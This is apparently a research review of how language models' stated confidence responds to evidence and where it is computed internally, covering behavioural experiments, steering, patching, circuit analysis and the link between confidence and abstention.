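This measure fails when the model's answers don't vary from one attempt to the next. In 41 of the 400 cases, GPT-4o mini was always right with the passage and always gave the same wrong answer without it. One question was what "AFC" stands for. The passage is about the Super Bowl, so the correct answer is American Football Conference, but without the passage the model always answered Asian Football Confederation.

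| Questions | With the passage | Without the passage | Entropy without the passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 54 | Always right | Always right | 0 |
| 41 | Always right | Same wrong answer every time | 0 |
| 175 | Always right | Answers vary | Above 0 |

The other 130 questions fit none of these patterns. Entropy can't distinguish the first row from the second, although the model got 41 of those 95 questions (43%) wrong without the passage.

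Decomposing the entropy doesn't help. Its parts can't be negative, so if the total is zero, every part is zero and there is nothing to attribute to ambiguity or missing knowledge. Van Buuren's formula gives the passage a share of zero in these cases, even though the passage changed the answer from always wrong to always right.

The AFC question is also ambiguous without its passage, so input clarification ensembling might still detect a problem. But Nan and colleagues' entropy threshold would exclude the question.

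Ten samples can also miss uncertainty. An answer with a probability of 0.9 will come up ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Token probabilities or stated confidence might have shown some uncertainty in the 41 cases, but van Buuren measured neither.

### Stated confidence and the available evidence

Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, did ask for stated confidence. They gave 286 gene-disease pairs to Claude Opus 5 and asked, for each pair, whether a drug programme that had completed Phase II clinical trials went on to a later phase. The standard prompt named the gene and disease and included a dossier of mostly genetic evidence. They then changed the names, the dossier or both.

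| Prompt | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names without the dossier | 0.836 | 0.722 |
| Names and dossier | 0.783 | 0.725 |
| Dossier with the names hidden | 0.531 | 0.639 |
| False names | 0.202 | 0.711 |

Over ten conditions, accuracy varied by 63 percentage points and mean stated confidence by only 12.

Some of these results don't count against the model. Removing the dossier barely changed its confidence, but the dossier was of little use. A simple classifier that used only the genetic data did no better than always guessing the more common outcome, and Claude was more accurate without the dossier. The false names are also a harsh test, because a model that relies on what it recalls about a gene has no reason to become less confident unless it is told the name is false.

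Hiding the names provides better evidence of a problem. The model's accuracy fell by 25 points, to roughly the level of guessing, but its confidence fell by only 9 points, even though the names were visibly missing from the input.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. One test added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Another replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table gives average stated confidence.

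| Model | Original question | Strongest warning | Correct option removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.691 |
| GPT-4o | 0.909 | 0.895 | 0.863 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.901 | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.908 | 0.895 | 0.970 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.987 | 0.971 | 0.998 |

Neither test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed clinical information, although they conclude that confidence is largely insensitive to its loss. The warnings accompanied intact questions, and accuracy hardly changed, so it was reasonable for a model to ignore the warnings.

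The second test is fairer because none of the remaining medical answers was correct. GPT-5 became noticeably less confident, while Llama 3 and Mistral became more confident. No model chose "insufficient information" more than 38% of the time. That option described the problem poorly, though, because the question still contained all its original information and only the right answer was missing from the list. A test of missing evidence would delete a symptom or laboratory result that a doctor would need.

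Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, changed the evidence itself. They gave trivia questions to small models from 2023 and 2024, along with a correct passage, an irrelevant one, or a falsified one in which a language model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. On average across four models, stated confidence was higher with the correct passage than with the irrelevant one in 66% of cases when the model answered before rating its confidence, and in 79% when it rated its confidence without answering first. Confidence was higher with the correct passage than with the falsified one in only about 20% of cases under either method.

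Ties count as failures, which helps explain why the 20% is lower than guessing would give. A model that trusts both passages equally will often give them the same score. The falsified passages persuaded the models, whose accuracy with them was only 30% to 41%. So stated confidence responded to whether a passage was relevant but rarely to whether it was true, which a model can judge only if it already knows something about the answer.

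### Relevant and irrelevant updates

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses invented words to avoid the problem of prior knowledge. In one task, the model learns that a category has some property and that its subcategories normally inherit it. It then receives new facts one at a time and, after each, says whether a particular subcategory or object has the property. The answer can change after a fact about the same branch of the hierarchy, but not after one about a neighbouring branch.

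Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, out of "yes", "no" and "unknown". The researchers divide the average change in confidence after relevant updates by the average change after irrelevant ones, so a ratio above 1 should mean that relevant updates change confidence more. They also report how often an irrelevant update made the model switch to a wrong answer.

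| Model | Ratio, easy | Ratio, hard | Wrong switches, easy | Wrong switches, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, non-thinking | 1.19 | 1.07 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.82 | 36.2% | 31.9% |

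Only GPT-5.1 and non-thinking Qwen3-32B had ratios above 1 at both levels of difficulty. Sadhu and colleagues take this to mean that most models fail to filter out irrelevant information.

The ratio is a poor measure of this, however, because the correct answer can change. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, then learns a fact that makes "no" correct and gives "no" a probability of 0.95. It has reversed its view, but the probability of the correct answer is still 0.95. The researchers also measure each change from the start of the conversation, so a shift caused by an earlier relevant fact can count as a reaction to a later irrelevant one. In thinking mode, Qwen3-32B answered correctly after 99.8% of the irrelevant updates on easy questions, yet its ratio was below 1.

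The wrong switches are easier to interpret. They are strong evidence that irrelevant facts often mislead Llama 3.1 8B and, less often, the 70B version, but they don't show the same problem in Gemma 4 31B or the thinking version of Qwen3-32B.

### Phrases in the reasoning

A model's own wording may also affect its confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) studied seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After a model wrote out its reasoning, they added "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability of the option it chose. They then used regression to find words and short phrases that predicted this probability.

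In R1 Qwen, a small reasoning model, phrases such as "options hmm" were associated with higher confidence, and "perhaps" and "really stuck" with lower confidence. Ozaki and colleagues emphasise that the phrases differ from human expressions of doubt such as "uh" and "I am unsure", though "perhaps" and "really stuck" are unsurprising signs of low confidence. These two phrases may not cause the low confidence, since a hard question could lead a model both to write "really stuck" and to divide its probability among several options.

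To test for causation, the researchers told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence (suppression) or to use them (injection). They report the effects as calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bins by confidence. Calibration error also changes when accuracy does, so it is hard to tell from these results how confidence changed.

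Each model's average confidence can be estimated from Ozaki and colleagues' figures. It can't exceed the model's accuracy plus its calibration error, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. They report that all seven models were overconfident, so the sum should be a reasonable estimate. The last three columns give these sums.

| Model | Error, ordinary | Error, suppression | Error, injection | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, suppression | Confidence, injection |
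| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 0.961 | 0.948 | 0.928 |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.957 | 0.992 | 0.982 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 0.925 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.923 |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.603 | 0.706 | 0.542 |
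| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 0.945 | 0.782 | 0.377 |

Suppression reduced calibration error in six of the seven models, and the reduction was statistically significant in four. But it seems to have lowered confidence in only four models and raised it in the other three. R1 Qwen3's calibration, for example, improved because its accuracy rose from 76% to 83%.

The injection results are even harder to reconcile with the idea that these phrases raise confidence. Calibration error fell in five of the seven models, and estimated confidence also fell in five, although the paper describes the models as becoming more overconfident. In Phi-4 mini, accuracy dropped from 66% to 25%, roughly chance, so the instruction seems to have disrupted the model's ability to answer the questions.

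The suppression prompt mentioned overconfidence as well as listing phrases to avoid. It reduced calibration error by 0.081 for Nemotron and 0.157 for Phi-4 mini. A prompt that only told the models to avoid the phrases reduced it by 0.011 and 0.089, respectively.

Lowering the probability of the phrases while the model writes is a cleaner intervention because it needs no instructions. It reduced calibration error in several of the five models tested and generally preserved accuracy. Banning the phrases completely gave inconsistent results and made Qwen2.5 much less accurate.

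Ozaki and colleagues also checked whether the length of the reasoning could explain their results, since suppression made it considerably shorter. Length had no consistent relationship with confidence across the models, which argues against that explanation. But the same check raises a doubt about the phrases. Among answers with reasoning of similar length, average confidence was nearly identical under suppression, injection and the ordinary prompt. Taken at face value, this means that the changes in calibration error came mostly from accuracy, or from a different spread of confidence across questions. (Phi-4 mini must be an exception, because its average confidence under injection can't have been above 0.377.)

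The phrases also varied between models. Several models shared short ones, such as "final answer" for high confidence and "mistake" for low confidence, but few shared longer ones. Even a shared phrase could affect confidence much more in one model than in another, and sometimes had the opposite effect. A list of phrases that affect confidence in one model is therefore a poor guide to what affects it in another.

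### Unrelated text and earlier answers

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) give the best evidence that something irrelevant can change stated confidence. They cut the last 64 tokens from Qwen3-32B's reasoning on mathematics problems and asked the model how confident it was in the partial solution. They then asked again, keeping the partial solution the same but changing the material before the problem. The table shows how often the model gave the highest possible confidence score.

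| Material before the problem | Reasoning written without extra text | Reasoning written after a long extract from Shakespeare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.0% | 41.2% |
| 128 tokens of irrelevant text | 68.0% | 48.2% |
| 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| An unrelated conversation | 78.4% | 64.4% |

Because the problem and the partial solution stay the same within each column, neither can explain the differences. The experiment doesn't show which scores are better calibrated, but the same reasoning can't justify both sets.

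The irrelevant text also made the model quicker to stop reasoning. When Rodionov and colleagues let it continue from nearly finished reasoning, it stopped within 64 tokens 46% of the time if 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem, and 21% of the time if none did. With the irrelevant text, it was also less likely to write "wait" or "alternatively", words that often introduce another check.

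Crossed-repair tests that rely on stated confidence need unrelated text as a control, even when the added document is short. Adding 128 tokens of unrelated text, about a paragraph, raised the share of top confidence scores by 6 or 7 percentage points.

A model's earlier answer can also affect its confidence. In *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (2026), Kumaran and colleagues had models answer a question, receive advice, and answer again, with their first answer either visible or hidden. Seeing the first answer made the models more confident in it and less likely to change it, even though it contained no new evidence, since the model had produced it from the same question.

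Advice is different because it should affect confidence. Suppose a model is 70% sure of one of two answers and an independent adviser is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, agreement should multiply the odds on the model's answer by 7/3, raising its confidence to about 84%, and disagreement should divide them by 7/3, lowering it to 50%. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave contrary advice too much weight compared with supportive advice. The same model can therefore keep an answer because it can see that it gave it, but abandon it too readily when an adviser disagrees.

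### Poor responses to evidence and unfaithful explanations

Several of these experiments support the conclusion that confidence responds poorly to evidence. To show that a model's explanation of its confidence is unfaithful, researchers also need to collect the explanation and compare it with how the confidence responded.

If Claude Opus 5 had said its confidence in the drug predictions came from the genetic evidence, it would usually have been wrong, because removing the dossier of evidence hardly changed its average confidence. Its confidence did drop when Brilli and Georgila hid the gene and disease names, which would have supported an explanation based on recognising them. That explanation could correctly identify the cause of Claude's confidence even though that confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

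None of the experiments on passages, drug programmes or medical questions asked the models to explain their confidence, though Ozaki and colleagues and Rodionov and colleagues had the models' written reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues read Qwen3-32B's reasoning and found only brief remarks dismissing the Shakespeare text as irrelevant. The text was irrelevant to the mathematics problem, so the remarks were correct. They would be unfaithful only if the model had offered them as an explanation of what affected its confidence.

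Sadhu and colleagues came closest to collecting explanations. In a second task, based on general rules with exceptions, they asked the models whether each update strengthened, weakened or did not affect the support for a conclusion. When an update undermined a conclusion that GPT-5 mini had accepted, the model labelled it "weakening" 95% of the time but revised its answer correctly only 20% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85% and 15%.

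The labels also depended on question order. When six other models had to label the update before answering, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at recognising weakening updates fell from 97% to 26%, and non-thinking Qwen3-32B's fell from 80% to 41%. The models may therefore have inferred many of the original labels from the answers they had just given.

Even so, these labels describe how an update affects the argument, not how it affected the model's confidence. A model that labels an update "weakening" and still answers "yes" may have lowered its probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.60, in which case the label would accurately describe both. The published results can't show whether this happened, because Sadhu and colleagues analysed changes in probability only for the category hierarchies and collected the labels only for the rules with exceptions.

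## Where stated confidence is computed inside the model

Most of the experiments so far change what a model reads and then measure its confidence. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can also change its internal state while it runs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find out when a model computes its stated confidence, and from what information.

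A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. Gemma 3 27B, the main model in the study, has 62 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at a token can reflect only the text up to that point. After the last layer, the activations at the final token determine the probability of each possible next token.

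### Two hypotheses

The researchers showed Gemma a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break. They then asked for a confidence rating, as one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended in a colon, after which Gemma gave its rating without first writing out any reasoning.

Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence at the colon by attending to the question and answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it computes its confidence as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result in the activations of a nearby token, and retrieves it when it has to give a rating.

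The line break is the first token after the answer and comes before the request for a rating. If the activations there encode confidence, the model must have computed it without being prompted. The token after the line break served as a control.

### Five interventions

**Steering** adds a chosen pattern, or direction, to the activations. The researchers computed the direction by taking Gemma's average activations on 25 questions it had rated "Almost certain" and subtracting its average activations on 25 it had rated "No chance". Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction doesn't just reflect whether the answer was right. Adding it at the line break raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered stated confidence, which shouldn't happen if the model works out confidence only at the colon. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best in layers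 30 to 35, and steering at the control token had no effect. Stronger steering pushed activations slightly outside their usual range, but it did so at the control token too, so general disruption doesn't explain the result.

**Patching** tests whether the line break holds enough information to restore confidence. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, restoring the line break shouldn't help, because the model would still compute its confidence at the colon from the averaged answer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control token. Restoring the colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, but those activations lead almost directly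 to the rating.

**Noising** tests whether the model's confidence ratings depend on its activations at the line break. The researchers replaced those activations with their average over 100 other questions, half with high confidence and half with low. This partly disrupted the ratings, which suggests that some information about confidence is stored there.

These results don't rule out that the line break only stores a copy of the answer, which the model then assesses at the colon. A swapping experiment tests this by moving the line break's activations from one question to another. If the activations hold only the answer's content, the effect shouldn't depend on how confident the model was about the question they came from. But activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence question's rating. Both changes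 were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence.

**Blocking attention** stops one token from reading another. The table shows how often this changed Gemma's rating with the full prompt.

| Connection blocked | Ratings changed |
| --- | --- |
| Colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| All later tokens reading the line break | 20% |
| All later tokens reading the last answer token | 50% |
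| The same, except that the line break can still read it | 20% |
| All later tokens reading any of the answer | 70% |
| The same, except that the line break can still read it | 40% |

The just-in-time hypothesis predicts a large effect in the top row, but the change was no bigger than when the researchers blocked attention from the colon to the control token. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break also had no effect with this prompt, but it changed up to 21% of ratings with a much shorter one. This suggests that in the full prompt the information also travels through other tokens.

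The last row is a problem for a simple version of cached retrieval. When the line break was the only token after the answer that could attend to all of it, 40% of ratings still changed. The more than one hundred tokens between the line break and the colon include the request for a rating. The experiment rules out that the model assesses the answer only at the colon, but the model might still reassess its answer while processing the request.

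### What the stored confidence represents

To test whether stated confidence is a report of stored token probabilities, the researchers tried to predict Gemma's stated confidence from six summaries of its answer tokens' probabilities, such as the average and minimum. Together, the summaries explained 10.0% of the variance. Layer 40 activations at the line break explained a further 38.0%.

They also intervened at the token just before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first token. If stated confidence came from the same signal that produced the answer, changing these activations should change the rating. Steering, patching and noising them had no effect on the rating.

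Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. There is good evidence that it is more than a report of token probabilities, but the 38.0% figure measures what a researcher can read from the activations, which may differ from what the model uses. The figure comes from layer 40, while interventions on the line break worked best in layers 21 to 26, and the model seemed to retrieve the information at the colon in layers 30 to 36. They also found readable information about confidence at tokens where interventions had no effect.

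A separate evaluation also isn't necessarily better than token probability at predicting whether an answer is correct. For Gemma's answers, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. The researchers didn't compare stated confidence with answer entropy, so stated confidence could still follow the agreement among samples quite closely. It could do so while having little to do with token probabilities, because those also depend on how many wordings an answer has.

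### Other models and other pathways

The main pattern also appeared in Gemma with numerical ratings, and on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It held for Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had a weaker effect.

Results were mixed for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Restoring the line break after its answer recovered much of the lost confidence, and swapping the line break moved the ratings, mainly upwards. But adding noise to the line break had no effect. Information about confidence had built up through the reasoning trace and was as readable at the trace's last token as at the line break, so the model could probably get it from the trace instead.

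Most effects were partial, even in Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues expect this when they change one token in one layer. They regard cached retrieval as the main pathway in these settings, but not the only one. They didn't test small changes in prompt wording, or instructions to sound confident or uncertain.

### A circuit that inflates confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence in wrong answers. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, as if the model had given it, and measured how this changed the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. They kept the cases where this preference fell sharply, meaning that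 the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

They then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to this difference. A circuit of 3,000 connections, out of more than half a million, accounted for most of it. Cutting those connections removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings in the four settings tested. The components that mattered most were in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for every dataset.

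To reduce overconfidence, the researchers steered the ten most important components away from the overconfident pattern at the last token of the prompt. The table shows calibration error before steering and at the best of several steering strengths.

| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |
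| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |

A check on Qwen2.5-7B produced similar gains. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because the strength was chosen for its results on the same questions. Platt scaling, a standard formula that adjusts the ratings afterwards without changing the model, gave a lower calibration error in all four comparisons. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat such methods, and treat the improvement mainly as evidence that the circuit contributes to overconfidence.

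The most informative experiment was a control on Qwen2.5-3B that replaced the model's wrong answers with four kinds of alternative. In the paper's example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings | Top ten components shared with the original circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
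| Correct answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the replacement was true, false or absurd. The circuit seems to respond to whether the answer is the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it is correct. But the researchers had selected cases where a true replacement lowered the model's confidence. In cases where a true replacement raised it, the ten most important components were all different, so other parts of the model may respond to correctness.

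In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a probe in eight models to predict from the final layer's activations how often a model would answer a question correctly. When they disabled or restored parts of a model, the probe's estimate and the model's accuracy mostly changed together. They concluded that uncertainty arises in the same parts of the model as factual recall. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, but the probe measured uncertainty that researchers can read from the activations, while Zhao and colleagues studied the confidence a model states. In Qwen2.5-3B, the circuits for stated confidence and factual recall seem to share only three of their ten most important components. A model could therefore have useful information about its own accuracy but rely on it very little when rating its confidence.

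### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on four datasets. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another asked it only to rate its confidence that it could solve the problem. They trained two probes on the activations at the end of each prompt, one to predict how often the model would be right over 50 attempts and the other to predict its stated confidence.

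Both probes worked, and each corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity of the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Removing ten directions that predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its predictive power, which suggests that the model's signals for accuracy and confidence are largely separate.

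Miao and Ungar got a less tidy result when, instead of training probes, they subtracted average activations for low values from those for high values. The similarity reached 0.26 with the prompt that asked only for confidence and fell to −0.63 with a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging it. But the second prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must come from the instructions, or from whatever the model does internally in response to them.

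Steering along a confidence direction raised or lowered the model's stated confidence. On competition mathematics, Llama's average rating was 45% without steering, 18% with strong negative steering and 86% with strong positive steering. The researchers found this direction by prompting the model for different levels of confidence, for example by telling it to assume it was probably wrong. The direction may therefore represent an instruction to sound unsure, which would explain why it is so weakly related to accuracy.

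They then combined the two signals, using the first probe to estimate the model's chance of being right on each question and steering its stated confidence towards that estimate. Calibration error on the mathematics problems fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This is good evidence that the activations contain an estimate of accuracy that the model doesn't normally state. It doesn't show that the model has learned to use that estimate, because the probe supplies the number and the steering moves the stated confidence towards it.

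### Where the three accounts agree and conflict

All three studies find that researchers can change a model's stated confidence by altering certain internal activity, mostly in the middle or later layers. They also find that stated confidence draws on something other than the best predictor of accuracy, whether that predictor is token probability or a separate internal signal.

The studies disagree about whether stated confidence reflects an evaluation of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues think it does, Zhao and colleagues find a circuit that barely responds to correctness, and Miao and Ungar find a confidence direction unrelated to accuracy. Different tasks explain part of the disagreement. Miao and Ungar ask for a rating before the model answers, so it can't retrieve an assessment stored with the answer. Zhao and colleagues select confident errors, where any evaluation of the answer has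 already failed, and intervene only at the end of the prompt, so they would miss an assessment stored earlier. Their models are also much smaller than Gemma 3 27B.

Kumaran's and Zhao's accounts may describe two stages of one process, in which the model stores an assessment after its answer and later components add a bias towards high ratings. One test would be to replace Gemma's answers with true, plausible and absurd alternatives, and then swap the activations at the line break. If the stored state evaluates the answer, activations from a true replacement should produce higher stated confidence than those from an absurd one.

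### What carries confidence and what caused it

These experiments don't show why the model was unsure. Suppose Gemma gives two questions the same low rating, one because "first movie" is ambiguous and the other because it never learned the fact. Swapping their activations at the line break should leave both ratings about the same, whether those activations store only the amount of doubt or also its cause. So even though the stored state controls the rating, and other research links it to abstention, it could contain no information about what caused the doubt.

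After each swap, the experimenter could also ask the model why it is unsure. If the model cited ambiguity after activations from an ambiguous question were swapped into a question about a forgotten fact, the stored state would probably contain information about the source of the uncertainty. Swaps between two ambiguous questions would show how much of the change in the model's explanation comes from the other question's content.

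### Looking for signals of particular sources

Several studies look for internal signals of particular sources of uncertainty. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect unanswerable questions in six models. The probes transferred well between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 for mathematics problems with missing information. But they show what researchers can read from the activations, which may not be what drives confidence. The same is true of Ahdritz and colleagues' probes for uncertainty about single tokens.

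Other researchers have manipulated a signal for ambiguity inside the model. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) traces the signal to a few neurons and reports that steering them turns confident answers into abstentions. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, compared activations for ambiguous sentences with those for clear rewrites of them. Steering along the difference made models more likely to call a sentence ambiguous. The effect was weak, but larger for sentences that were ambiguous.

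This steering can also produce a false explanation. Without it, the model described a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born as containing no ambiguity. After the researchers added the ambiguity direction, the model described the same question's wording as "slightly ambiguous" on the grounds that several people have held the title, even though the word "current" specifies which one is meant.

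Nikas and colleagues also tested whether the direction could improve confidence, which they measured mainly from token probabilities. Steering improved calibration only sporadically. Fine-tuning that encouraged the model to change mainly along the ambiguity directions worked much better, reducing Llama-3.3-70B's calibration error on AmbigQA from 0.543 to 0.090. But ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.127, and the same method with random directions reduced it to 0.136, so most of the gain didn't depend on using the ambiguity directions. They acknowledge that they didn't compare ambiguity with general uncertainty or difficulty.

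Braun and colleagues come closest to separating several sources of uncertainty and intervening on each. They built four directions in the model's activations, for ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each direction, they estimated which activations make the model likely to produce words such as "ambiguous" and "unclear", then subtracted the equivalent for words of certainty. They then adjusted the four directions to be at right angles to each other, so the separation between them is partly a product of the method. As a check, they compared pairs of prompts that created each kind of uncertainty without naming it. The differences in activations also corresponded to fitting words, such as "controversial" for conflicting evidence.

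Sample responses from Braun and colleagues show that steering Qwen3.5-27B along these directions could make it hesitate even on simple questions, so the directions influence what the model writes. Showing that the directions represent separate causes would require an internal version of the crossed-repair test. Suppressing the ambiguity direction should raise stated confidence more on ambiguous questions than on questions about forgotten facts, and suppressing the incompleteness direction should raise it more on questions about forgotten facts.

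Evidence from models that process video suggests such a test might give a mixed result. *TRAPSBench* (2026) derives directions from different kinds of unanswerable questions and uses them to make models abstain. A direction from badly worded questions about intact videos also caused abstention when the problem was visual, and directions from visual problems caused abstention on badly worded questions. This suggests a shared signal for "cannot answer". But directions from truncated videos of chaotic scenes worked on similar videos and transferred poorly to other problems, so at least some of the signal seems to depend on the source of the problem.

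## Does stated confidence estimate correctness or readiness to commit?

Internal activity controls the confidence a model states, but what the stated number measures is less clear. Prompts usually ask how likely an answer is to be correct. The rating might instead reflect how ready the model is to stand by the answer. Likely correctness and readiness differ if the model readily stands by wrong answers. Researchers can compare the two by asking for a rating and then letting the model withhold its answer.

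### Confidence and the choice to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, rescaled to improve calibration. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

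GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and abstained on 56.6%, which raised its accuracy on the questions it answered to 69.1%. Its confidence, measured earlier from token probabilities, predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording, or how easily a search found relevant text. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. That figure is uncertain, because the coefficients for their simplest model, with confidence as the only predictor, give 56%.

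To test for causation, they steered Gemma 3 27B both ways along a single direction, at the last token of the prompt, on 500 questions. The direction separates two other sets of 25 questions, one on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and one on which it preferred its answer only slightly. The table shows averages over layers 30 to 40.

| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
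| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The steering results are strong evidence that an internal signal controls whether the model answers, but weaker evidence that this signal estimates correctness. The researchers chose their examples partly by how little the model favoured abstaining, so the steering direction could represent willingness to answer instead.

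Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. Because Gemma always picked the most probable option, shifting probability to the real answers is almost the same as deciding to answer, so this split doesn't settle the question either.

The models also rated their confidence in words. In all four, adding these ratings to the token probabilities improved predictions of abstention. But the ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. The researchers suggest that models can detect errors using information that their output probabilities lack, but another of their results counts against this. They trained a probe to predict correctness from Gemma's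 activations, and the part of its prediction not shared with the two confidence measures predicted abstention with an AUROC of only 0.51, about chance.

### The decision-truth gap

If the extra information in stated confidence isn't about errors, it might be about whether the model will commit to its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests this in eight models, four of them reasoning models. Each model answers a question and then, in a separate prompt, rates how likely its answer is to be correct. A third prompt repeats the question and answer and has the model decide whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The rating prompt doesn't mention this later decision.

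The decision-truth gap compares how well a confidence measure predicts the two outcomes:

Gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means the measure predicts the model's behavior better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The table gives the AUROCs for the four models without reasoning on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that Kumaran converted to multiple choice. Stated confidence here is one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

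| Model | Stated confidence, abstention | Stated confidence, correctness | Token probability, abstention | Token probability, correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

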